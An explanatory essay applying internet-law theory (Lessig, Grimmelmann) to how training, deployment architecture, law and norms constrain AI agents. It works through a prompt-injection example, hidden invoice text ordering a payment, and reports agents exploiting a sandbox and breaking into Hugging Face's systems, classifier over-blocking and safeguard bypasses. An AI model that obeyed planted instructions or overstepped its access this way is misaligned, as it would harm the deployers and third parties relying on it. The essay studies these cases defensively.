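# Governing AI Behavior Through Deployment Architecture: A Comparison with Training, Law and Norms

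## What does it mean to regulate behavior through architecture?

Architectural regulation shapes behavior by changing what an environment makes possible, easy or hard, instead of threatening a penalty. A speed limit relies on the threat of a fine, while a speed bump jolts any car that crosses it too fast, so it slows even drivers who have never read the traffic code. Legal scholars developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how software regulates people's behavior on the internet. It now applies to artificial intelligence because the companies that build and run AI systems have to limit what both the systems and their users do.

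Those companies, and the people who want to influence them, have several tools for shaping AI behavior. A company can train a system to behave in certain ways. It can also build limits into the deployment architecture, meaning everything around the trained system that determines who can reach it, what instructions it receives, what it can do and what records are kept. Legislatures can pass statutes, courts can award damages, and engineers, customers and journalists can hold companies to norms that aren't in any statute. Internet law offers a good common vocabulary for comparing these tools, although it fits AI imperfectly in a couple of places.

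### Rules in the design of networks

Reidenberg (1997) argued in *Lex Informatica* that rules about information come from technology as well as from governments. A technology's capabilities and its designers' choices impose rules on everyone who takes part, and even a user's own settings create local defaults. For example, a messaging network that stores every message has a retention policy even if nobody wrote one down.

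The Latin name alludes to *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants worked out among themselves as they traveled between jurisdictions. Katyal (2022) explains in *Lex Reformatica* that Reidenberg saw internet users in a similar position, constantly crossing borders and encountering conflicting laws. The parallel is loose because merchants made the customs that bound them, while most users of a network had no hand in designing it.

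Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand, recognize and encourage these technical rules. Katyal, writing about 25 years later, is less hopeful, and says that privacy, equality and due process were among the things that suffered when technological norms developed with little legal regulation. Katyal also credits Reidenberg's theory as the foundation for the better-known later work of the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

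### Lessig's four modalities

Lessig was arguing against a popular belief of the time, that governments could not regulate the internet because its users were anonymous and scattered across borders. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the internet has no fixed nature. People designed it one way and could redesign it another way, and some designs make regulation much easier than others. (The title answers Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had told a conference that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a law of the horse.)

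Pornography was one of Lessig's test cases. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but a website operator in 1999 could not, because every request looked alike. This difference in the setting made the same statute and the same social disapproval much less effective online than in a shop.

From cases like this Lessig built a general scheme. Four kinds of constraint, which Lessig calls modalities, bear on anyone's behavior, and the total regulation a person faces is the sum of the four:

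- Law constrains through the threat of punishment by the state.
- Norms constrain through the disapproval of a community, from a cold look to ostracism.
- Markets constrain through price.
- Architecture constrains through the way the world is, or the way somebody has built it. A wall stops people from snooping. A highway between two neighborhoods discourages their residents from mixing.

On a network, code serves as the architecture. Lessig uses "code" to mean the software and hardware that make the network what it is, such as software that keeps a page closed until the user enters a password.

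The modalities constrain behavior at different times. Lessig (2006), in *code v2*, gives the example of a neighbor who leaves an air-conditioned house empty for the weekend. Trespass law and neighborly norms forbid going in, but they penalize an intruder only after the fact. The lock on the door acts while the intruder is trying to enter. Price also acts at the time of the behavior it constrains, since anyone who wants to buy an air conditioner must pay to get it.

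People can also internalize norms, though. Most people feel that breaking into a neighbor's house is wrong as soon as they think of it, before anyone could disapprove. Lessig calls this a subjective constraint, and it can develop around any of the four modalities. A child who has been burned by a flame avoids touching one again. Law works this way too for the many people who pay their taxes without thinking about prison. The more deeply someone has internalized a rule, the more it resembles a lock, because it constrains them before they act. Lessig adds that internalizing a rule takes work and that the individual has to choose to do it.

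Architecture also differs from law and norms in that it doesn't need people to carry it out. Laws depend on police and courts, whereas a lock works with nobody present. Lessig's example is the launching of nuclear missiles, which originally depended on crews in the silos obeying an order. In tests, the army found this arrangement increasingly unreliable because every order depended on somebody's judgment. Wiring all the missiles to one button would solve that problem but remove a check that may be worth having. Architecture also works on people who don't know about it. A lock stops a thief who is unaware of it, while a law deters only people who have heard of it. This is why critics worry about constraints that the public cannot see.

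### Direct and indirect regulation

Smoking shows how the four modalities combine. In the United States, the law sets a minimum age for buying cigarettes and forbids smoking on airplanes. Norms have more influence day to day. For example, a passenger in someone else's car asks before lighting up. Price limits how much people smoke. The design of the cigarette also affects smoking, since nicotine makes it harder to quit and a strong smell limits where people will tolerate it.

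Suppose a government wants people to smoke less. It could ban smoking, which is direct regulation because the law threatens smokers themselves with a penalty. It could also tax cigarettes to change the market, pay for advertisements that make smoking look repellent to change norms, or require manufacturers to cut the nicotine to change the cigarette's architecture. Lessig calls these last three indirect regulation, because the law changes the market, norms or architecture, which then affects the smoker. Governments usually mix these methods. Lessig asks which mix gives a regulator the best return, and which values come with each choice.

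In 1994, Congress regulated crime indirectly, through the design of telephone networks, without imposing new rules on criminals. Digital switching had made calls harder to tap. Lessig recounts in *The Constitution of Code* that Congress could have raised criminal penalties to make up for the lost enforcement. Instead, it passed the Digital Telephony Act, which required telephone companies to choose network designs that police could tap.

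Lessig expected regulation through architecture to become much more common. In the physical world, laws are easier to change than buildings. Online, programmers can change code quickly and users can often evade the law, so a legislature does well to put pressure on whoever writes the code. Lessig sketched a statute under which web browsers would offer a "kids mode" that signals to websites that the user is a minor, and websites would have to block adult material when they received the signal. Two companies then produced about 90 percent of browsers and, as Lessig noted, were too prominent to evade the law, so the statute would affect millions of children without requiring anything of them.

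### Grimmelmann's amendment

Lessig treated code as a kind of architecture. Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) accepted most of Lessig's scheme but rejected that classification. Like a wall, software is automated, because it runs without further human involvement once the programmer has finished, and immediate, because it prevents the forbidden act rather than punishing it afterward. But software is also plastic, because programmers can build almost anything they can describe precisely. A wall treats everybody much the same, while a virtual soda machine could refuse to serve any customer who has ever kicked another virtual soda machine. That degree of detail is typical of law. Because software combines it with the automatic operation of a wall, Grimmelmann concluded that software should count as a fifth modality.

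Several consequences follow, and they recur wherever people regulate through software.

A constraint built into software takes the form of a rule. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably, which let a judge weigh the circumstances of each case. Because the programmer has settled the program's response to every input in advance, nobody can argue for an exception, and facts that emerge later cannot change a decision the program has already carried out.

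The rule may be opaque. Users see that one action is allowed and another refused, but often cannot work out what the rule is or who set it. Sometimes the programmers cannot work out the rule either. Grimmelmann gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its program fully determined its reply to any position, but its programmers could not have explained why it gave up a particular pawn.

People cannot ignore regulation by software the way they can often ignore the law. Neighbors settle many disputes by local custom without knowing or caring what the law provides, and courts don't get involved until one of them sues. Software, however, intervenes in every transaction. If it assigns something to the wrong person, the parties have to undo the result themselves, which takes time and money even when they agree on who should have it.

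Regulation through architecture can fail suddenly, because one mistyped character can open a security hole. Finding out whether a legal loophole works may take years, and a judge may close it anyway, but an attacker can test a software exploit in milliseconds and automate the testing. Software also applies its rules without a person there to notice when a result makes no sense.

Grimmelmann checked different systems against this list. Online marketplaces pass, because traders want clear rules and a crash rarely damages the goods. Systems that lock digital music and films against copying do much worse, because people try hard to break them and buyers and sellers can't bargain around a bad rule.

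### Does everything regulate?

According to *Regulation by Software*, a post on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, Dan Simon and other commenters objected that if every designed object regulates behavior, then so do toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes, and it is uninformative to say that software does. The post offered Grimmelmann's paper as an answer, on the grounds that software behaves so differently from ordinary objects that regulation by software is a distinct kind of regulation.

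A commenter on the post reasonably objected that even if software is buggier than a tennis shoe, or better at hiding its effects, this makes it unusual but doesn't show that calling it a regulator helps anyone think.

Lessig's example of stolen car radios offers a better reply. A government could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could electronically lock each radio to one car so that it will not play in another. Calling the lock regulation lets people compare it with the prison sentence on cost, severity and side effects. Squeaky soles are different because nobody has to choose between them and a law against sneaking. So the concept is useful where someone could set a design for its effect on conduct and where other means to the same end exist. This is narrower than Lessig's own usage, which counts even a person's inability to lift heavy objects, but it is enough to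 keep the claim from being empty. It also covers design choices made carelessly or by default, provided somebody could make them differently. Tien adds a reason to pay attention to such choices, warning that governments can use architectural regulation to distort how norms like privacy evolve.

AI easily meets this test. A company that does not want its system to delete customers' files can train it not to, instruct it not to, or withhold the ability to delete them. A legislature can penalize such deletions. These are real alternatives with different drawbacks.

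### Two regulated parties

Applying this scheme to AI requires a few technical terms. A *model* is a program that computes outputs, such as text, from inputs. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. *Training* is the process in which software adjusts the weights, using many examples and graded attempts, to bring the outputs closer to what the trainers want. *Runtime* is the time after training, when the model is in use. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, with limited human supervision. The *developer* is the organization that trains the model. The *deployer*, which may be the same organization, uses the model in a product or in its own work.

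Lessig drew the regulated party, a person, as a single dot surrounded by four constraints. With AI there are two regulated parties, the person using the system and the AI itself. A bank, for example, might deploy an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. A login page constrains the customer. A $100 refund limit in the payment software constrains the agent, even if a customer persuades it to offer more, and so also constrains what the customer can get.

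The split changes the role of law. The law can threaten a customer who lies to get a refund with punishment for fraud, but it cannot threaten the agent, which owns nothing and cannot go to prison. A legislature can therefore regulate the agent only indirectly, as in the smoking example, by imposing duties on the bank or the developer and relying on them to change the agent's training or surroundings. Someone could show the agent a statute, but it would work as an instruction, without the threat that makes law a distinct modality for people.

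Norms similarly work on people and organizations but not on a model. Public anger can shame a bank, and professional pride can restrain an engineer, but no community can shun a model. Its outputs often follow ordinary manners, but that is a result of training on enormous amounts of human writing.

| Lever | Acts directly on | When it acts | Nearest modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The AI system and, through its responses, the user | At each response, once training has set them | No clean match |
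| Deployment architecture | The AI system and the user | At the moment of action | Architecture, or software as a separate modality |
| Statute | Developers, deployers and users | Duties apply beforehand, penalties follow a breach | Law |
| Liability | Developers, deployers and users | After harm, and earlier where people expect to pay | Law |
| Norms | People in companies, and users | After a breach, and earlier where people have internalized them | Norms |

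Markets have no row of their own because they mostly work through the others. The bank pays for each use of the model, which limits how much checking it will pay for, and customers who dislike the agent can move their money to another bank.

### Why weights do not fit

Trained weights are hard to classify. To the customer, they look like architecture, because a refusal that results from training takes effect immediately, needs no enforcement, and blocks even customers who don't know the model was trained that way.

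From the AI system's side, weights differ from architecture in Lessig's sense, which surrounds the regulated party and removes options. Weights are inside the regulated party and leave its options unchanged. An agent trained to avoid large refunds is less likely to try issuing one, but it still can if the payment software will accept it.

Training produces a disposition that operates before the act. The closest thing in Lessig is the internalized constraint, such as that of a child who has learned about fire. But Lessig's individual has to choose to make a norm part of who they are, and has usually grown up under the influence of many other people. A developer sets a model's weights deliberately, in an industrial process, and can then run many identical copies. Lessig's early version of the scheme mentioned psychology only in a footnote, as one of the constraints related in complex ways to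 the main ones. That was reasonable when no regulator could manufacture a psychology. Weights are part disposition and part software, so they are best treated as a separate lever.

Model weights are also unusual as software. The programmer Grimmelmann describes can implement whatever she can describe precisely, but a developer who trains a model cannot write "never refund more than $100" into the weights as a line of code. The developer supplies examples and grades, and the training process finds weights that do well on them. The developer then has to test whether the model has learned the intended rule or something else that gives the same results on the examples.

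This affects deployment architecture as well, because much of it now relies on machine learning. The bank might add a classifier, a separate model that scores each conversation for signs of fraud and blocks those with high scores. The classifier acts automatically and immediately, and the customer cannot ignore it, but its decisions may be hard to predict.

Grimmelmann recognized that software can be unpredictable, and his paper uses Deep Blue as an example. He claimed that a program's response to each input is fixed in advance, even when no one can foresee it, and that the program exercises no judgment that could bend the facts of a case. A trained model technically fits the first part of this claim, because the same input yields the same scores when the weights are fixed. But nobody wrote the rule that produces those scores, so there is no text to consult when a result looks wrong, and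 a small difference in wording may change the result in a way no one intended. When models generate text, the software around them often picks partly at random among likely next words, so the same customer can ask the same question twice and get different answers.

The second part of the claim holds up less well. "Signs of fraud" is closer to a standard than to a rule, and the classifier has to characterize the facts of each conversation before it can apply that standard. Grimmelmann said software lacked this layer of judgment, but here the classifier supplies it without a human judge. This lets the bank act on patterns that no programmer could have listed, which fixed rules never allowed. It also introduces a new kind of error, because a persuasive customer can affect the classifier's result but not the $100 limit, which the payment software enforces by comparing two numbers.

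## How does deployment architecture constrain an AI system?

The refund limit and the fraud classifier are two of many checks that a company can place around a model. The company can do this because the model usually runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, and customers send it requests over the internet. Whoever runs those computers can inspect a request before it reaches the model and the response before anything acts on it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without these checks.

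*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a policy for releasing AI on the fact that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. Developers at the time mostly debated which models and code to publish. Releasing only some of the files needed to run a model is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model but withheld the code that generates its replies. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could make it work.

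Structured access needs two kinds of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use a system and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from retraining or copying the model to bypass the use controls. In an early example, OpenAI gave approved customers access to GPT-3 through a web interface. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could also monitor traffic, cut off violators and change the rules later. GPT-3 only produced text, so the danger lay in what people did with that text. Checks on an agent also have to cover its actions, because it acts by itself.

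### A fraudulent invoice

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens emailed invoices, compares them with purchase orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. It receives an invoice for €48,000 of timber with a real supplier's name and logo but a fraudster's bank account. The fraudster has also added white text on a white background, claiming that the finance director has approved the new account and wants the money sent today. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when someone plants instructions in material that a model will read.

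The table shows how the invoice moves through a fully equipped system. An agent repeats most of this loop many times, because opening the invoice takes one pass and looking up the purchase order takes another.

| Stage | Input | Decision | Output | Kind of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and access check | The furniture maker's credentials | May this customer use this model? | A connection or a refusal | Hard |
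| System prompt | The company's standing instructions | None | Instructions and invoice, joined into one text | Probabilistic |
| Input classifier | Everything the model is about to read | Does it resemble misuse? | A score | Probabilistic |
| Routing | The score and the customer's access level | Which model should answer? | The request, sent to a stronger or weaker model | Hard, given the score |
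| Model | Instructions, invoice and earlier steps | What comes next? | Text or a proposed action | Probabilistic |
| Output classifier | The model's response | Does it look harmful? | The response or a block | Probabilistic |
| Permission gate | The proposed action and the current state | Allow, deny or escalate? | An approved action, a refusal or a question for a person | Hard |
| Sandbox | An approved action | Are the files, networks and accounts within reach? | A result or an error | Hard |
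| Log | Every step | None at the time | A record | Neither |
| Update and shut-off | Logs, complaints, government orders | Change or stop the system? | New rules or no service | Hard |

A hard constraint blocks an action whenever its condition holds. A probabilistic constraint only makes the action less likely, because it depends on a score or on the model's own response. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, draws a related distinction between *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible, and *enforcement*, which detects and punishes one. Classifiers fit neither term well, since they act beforehand, like regimentation, but miss some cases. Ghoroghi also warns that the checking mechanism can be wrong. Even a hard constraint can therefore produce a bad result. If a hard rule checks payments against the company's list of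 bank accounts and the list is out of date, the rule will block the right payment every time.

### Who gets in, and which model answers

The access check does nothing about this invoice, because the furniture maker is a legitimate customer and the fraudster never logs in. Access checks work better when the danger comes from the customer, though someone with a stolen password can get past them. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers under a program named Project Glasswing. In June, it released one new model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which went to the general public with added safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The same request to the same model can therefore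 be treated differently depending on which customer sends it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows the same arrangement in November, with organizations applying for Mythos through verification programs.

The furniture maker's standing instructions, such as "never change bank details because of an email," come next. The model receives these together with the hidden text in the invoice, and nothing in the software forces it to follow the furniture maker's instructions rather than the hidden text.

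The input classifier might catch the hidden text if it scans the invoice as well as the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. But Anthropic designed them to detect dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, among others, and ordinary payment fraud would probably need its own classifier.

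An operator can route a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. At launch, when a classifier flagged a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. It did the same for suspected distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train a competitor. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A false alarm does less harm when the user still gets a decent answer, so the operator can flag more requests.

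Routing creates further problems for agents. Developers who build on Fable through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves, and if the furniture maker's software supplier forgot to, the agent would stop at a flagged invoice. The weaker model may also be easier to attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Operators can also hide routing from users. Fable 5 launched with a policy of making some requests about developing frontier language models less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologized and, two days after launch, promised to make those limits visible.

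If the invoice reaches the model, training may lead it to treat the changed bank details as a warning sign, or it may follow the hidden text. If it follows the text, the output classifier then checks a proposal to pay €48,000 for timber, which reads like any other payment. Only a comparison with the company's records would reveal the fraud.

### The permission gate

A permission gate makes that comparison. It is a function of two things, the state *s*, which includes the supplier register and the payments already made, and the action *a* that the agent proposes:

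*g*(*s*, *a*) → {allow, deny, escalate}

Three rules for the furniture maker might be:

1. If *a* pays a supplier at an account that differs from the one in the register, deny.
2. If *a* changes an account number in the register, escalate to a clerk.
3. If *a* would bring payments to one supplier over the past 24 hours to €50,000 or more, escalate.

The gate allows other actions on an approved list and denies everything else. If several rules apply, the strictest wins.

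Rule 1 stops the €48,000 payment, however convincing the hidden text was. The agent might then try to update the register, since the invoice describes the account as new. Rule 2 sends that request to a clerk, who phones the supplier on the number already on file and learns that it has not changed banks. Rule 3 would have missed this invoice because the fraudster priced it just under the limit. It would catch a second one the same afternoon, which is why the function needs the state as well as the action.

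A gate could also return a score. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a framework for controlling agents at runtime, describes a function from work by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy that estimates the probability of a violation. Its inputs are the agent's identity, its steps so far, its next action and the state of the organization. This can catch suspicious sequences that no single rule covers, but someone has to choose a threshold, and the gate becomes probabilistic. Besanson advises against having another language model judge each action, because it is slow and unpredictable in the same ways as the model under control.

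A gate fails if the agent can bypass it. An agent with a web browser and the company's bank password could log in and pay the fraudster directly. The strength of a rule therefore depends on where it is placed, and Besanson ranks four locations. A rule in the prompt is weakest because it works only if the model complies. Code in the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent, is stronger but leaves other routes open. A rule inside the payment tool is stronger again because the tool itself blocks the payment. The strongest location is outside the agent's process, for example at a bank that only accepts transfers to preregistered accounts. Even there, a clerk can wrongly approve an escalated request, perhaps after checking it by phoning the number on the fake invoice.

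### Sandbox, log and off switch

An approved action runs inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. Ableidinger (2026) explains in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that the default is dangerous because an agent on someone's laptop typically inherits that person's files, network access and credentials. The furniture maker's sandbox would include the invoice folder, the accounting system and the payment tool. It would leave out payroll and the open web, so the agent couldn't use a browser to get around the gate. Sandboxes are software and can have vulnerabilities. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit one to read files outside its sandbox, which the company rated as low severity.

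The log records what the agent read, proposed and did. It lets the company find out after a payment that the instruction came from the invoice, and notice if ten other invoices contain the same hidden text, but it can't stop the payment. Operators also use logs to improve the earlier stages. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A log is of little use if nobody reads it, or if it records only that "the agent paid the invoice" and omits which rules ran and who had authorized what.

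Finally, the operator can change the system or turn it off, which Shevlane considered a major advantage of hosting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case in which the company did both. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

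Because of a gap at the access stage, an order about some users led to a shutdown for all of them. A furniture maker whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have needed a second model or enough clerks to cover the agent's work for almost three weeks.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier detects 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others.

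- It catches 0.95 × 100 = 95 harmful requests and misses 5.
- It blocks 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 legitimate requests.

Fewer than 2 percent of the blocked requests are harmful. The operator can lower the threshold to catch some of the five harmful requests it still misses, but will then block more legitimate users. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the missed requests could do. Five bad invoices might cost the furniture maker a few hundred thousand euros, while five successful requests for help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic.

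Anthropic set Fable 5's thresholds with the worst cases in mind. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines went to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow harmless uses and retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Professional virology and drug design remained blocked.

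An average can hide how much refusals affect a particular group of users, such as scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from the testing company Vals AI, which scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused and then counting the refusals as failures. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent.

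Operators can also add more layers. If two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1 percent get through. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

The second factor is 10 percent only if the layers fail independently. If layer B misses half of the requests that got past A, 5 percent get through. If both layers miss the same requests, 10 percent still get through, and the second layer adds only false alarms. False alarms accumulate across layers, so two independent layers that each wrongly flag 0.5 percent of legitimate requests would block nearly 10,000 of them in the example above.

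Layers are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different evidence. The input classifier and the model both read the hidden text in the invoice, so wording that fools one may well fool the other. The permission gate, like the refund limit, only compares numbers, so the fraudster's wording can't make it fail, though an outdated register could.

### Checks outside the company

The furniture maker or the developer that hosts its model runs every check described so far, but the fraud also involves a supplier, a bank and a stranger with an email account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to these outside parties. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. It compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which improve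 road safety by changing the road, whereas driver training changes the driver.

Some of this infrastructure would show who is behind an agent. An *agent ID* uniquely identifies one running instance of an agent and can carry certificates about, for example, the tools it can use. *Identity binding* verifies a legal identity, such as a company's, and links the agent to it, possibly through an intermediary who reveals the name only when there is a legal reason. If the timber supplier sent its invoices through an agent bound to its legal identity, the furniture maker could reject any invoice without that link, and the fraudster would have to steal an identity instead of copying a logo.

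This only works if suppliers adopt it, and thieves can steal IDs. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already manage agents' identities and access, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that current tools do not settle who is legally responsible for what an agent does.

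Other proposals deal with the interaction itself and its aftermath. An *agent channel* would separate agents' traffic from people's, so that a bank could suspend payments by agents during an attack without interrupting human customers. *Incident reports* would let the furniture maker's agent warn the bank about the fraudster's account. A *rollback* would void the payment, as banks already do with some fraudulent transactions. Rollbacks can't reverse every harm, and they might make companies careless about prevention if somebody else bears the cost. *Oversight layers* would let a person reject an agent's action. Rollbacks and oversight layers are easier to get adopted because they help even a company that adopts them alone.

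### Writing and testing the rules

Chan and colleagues cataloged possible infrastructure. Besanson's SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints) has the narrower aim of turning a company's obligations into executable checks. Each constraint has five fields: its source, its class, the condition that triggers it, where the check runs and what happens next. A *hard* constraint must never be broken, a *soft* one may be broken for a declared penalty, and an *escalation* constraint hands control to a person. Checks run before, during or after an action, and a separate router handles escalations.

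Besanson's main example is a purchasing agent with a rule derived from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The rule holds any order of €50,000 or more for a human decision and denies it if nobody answers within 600 seconds. Neither number is in the statute. The company chooses them with its lawyers, so a system can follow its rules perfectly and still break the law.

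SARC keeps hard constraints separate from the reward, the score that an agent tries to maximize. Suppose a risky shortcut gains *G* when it works and incurs a penalty *M* when it causes a violation, which happens with probability *p*. An agent that maximizes its average reward takes the shortcut whenever (1 − *p*)*G* − *pM* > 0, which means *p* < *G*/(*G* + *M*). With a gain of €1,000 and a penalty of €1 million, it accepts any risk below about 1 in 1,000. Besanson concludes that no finite penalty can guarantee compliance in general. This is right when *p* is unknown. A designer who knew *p* could choose a penalty large enough to deter the shortcut, but companies seldom know the probability of rare violations precisely.

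Besanson tested the framework in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated 50 times. Large orders needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and spending was supposed to slow down once it reached €475,000 in 24 hours. The simulated agent's reward was the total amount spent, which gave it an incentive to break all three rules. The table shows the average number of events per run.

| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | Breaches of the spending limit | New suppliers without review | Escalations |
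|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterward | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

The zeros in the first column come from checking the order before it goes out, and simple workflow rules did this equally well. SARC reduced spending breaches by 89.5 percent compared with the policy engine because of a throttle that only SARC had in this test. Besanson acknowledges that a policy engine with the same throttle should do about as well. The added delay of 21 milliseconds per step was an assumption of the simulation. Nobody attacked the agent, so the test gives no information about hidden instructions in invoices.

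The perfect score also depends on perfect checks. When the checks overlooked 10 percent of violations and failed to run 5 percent of the time, 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval. Violations under SARC seem to depend on both errors in the checks and the number of opportunities for violations, although Besanson interprets the result as showing that the number of opportunities no longer matters. Those error rates let through 14.5 percent of attempts, or 3.9 of the 26.8 per run, which is close to the simulated result. A company that doubled its volume of risky orders should expect about twice as many to go through without approval.

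Escalation also causes delays, because people have to answer the requests. Besanson models this as a queue in which λ requests arrive per hour and *c* clerks each handle μ per hour. The average wait is *P*/(*c*μ − λ), where *P* is the probability that every clerk is busy. Two clerks who need six minutes per request can handle 20 an hour. At 8.4 requests an hour, roughly the load in the simulation, the wait averages a little over a minute. At 18 an hour, it would average almost 26 minutes, well over the 600-second limit, and the system would deny many legitimate orders because no one had reviewed them in time.

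## Can written instructions to a model work as rules?

The furniture maker could have skipped the permission gate and written its limit into the system prompt: "Ask a clerk before paying any supplier €50,000 or more in a day." The sentence takes a minute to write, and the agent would follow it on most days.

A system prompt is part of the deployment architecture, because the operator's software puts it in front of every request and users usually can't remove it. But it works by telling the model what to do, and the model can fail to comply, so it is more like a statute than a physical barrier, though no court or penalty enforces it. It also lacks the rigidity that Grimmelmann saw in software.

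One advantage of losing rigidity is that a written instruction can state a standard, such as "query anything the finance director would find odd." That standard might catch a timber invoice from a company that has only ever sold glue, a case that none of the gate's three rules covers.

### The order of authority

Instructions from different people often conflict, so developers train models to rank them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the highest rank to a small set of "root" rules that nobody can override. OpenAI's system-level rules come second and can vary with the product or the user's age. Instructions from companies that build on OpenAI's models come third. (OpenAI calls these customers "developers," but they are deployers, since OpenAI trained the model.) Users' instructions come fourth. Guidelines come last, and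 context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. The model should therefore treat the hidden text in the fraudulent invoice only as information about the invoice and ignore the instruction to pay.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), an OpenAI dataset for training models to follow such a ranking, treats it as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. Suppose *F* is the set that the higher-ranking instructions allow and *A* is the set that satisfies the next instruction. A natural way to write the update is:

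- If *F* and *A* overlap, the new set is *F* ∩ *A*.
- If they don't overlap, *F* stays as it was and the model disregards the lower instruction.

If the deployer requires English and the user asks for a short answer in French, the deployer's requirement overrides the request for French but not the request for brevity.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version updates the chain of command but keeps the basic division, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates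 Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

### Why the order depends on training

Software labels each message as coming from OpenAI, the deployer, the user or a tool. The model doesn't choose the label, but how it responds to the label depends on its training.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues showed how much difference training makes. They built 9,544 examples in which two instructions conflict. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the upper and lower case letters of the system message. They then trained two small open-weight models to prefer the response that obeys the system message.

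Hardly anyone needs a model to do the training task itself, but the training also helped with realistic conflicts, such as a planted command in a software repository. Each model's score under conflict, divided by its score without one, rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, while average performance on tasks without conflicts barely changed. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the newly trained models, as a determined fraudster would.

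Chen and colleagues also cite a recent failure outside the laboratory. OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they thought it might hold information useful for their test tasks. Some had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how often models follow the ranking, testing 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. Average compliance was 84.6 percent when the user contradicted the system prompt, and 69.6 percent when the conflicting instruction arrived in a tool result, as it does with the invoice. On the tool-result scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4 percent.

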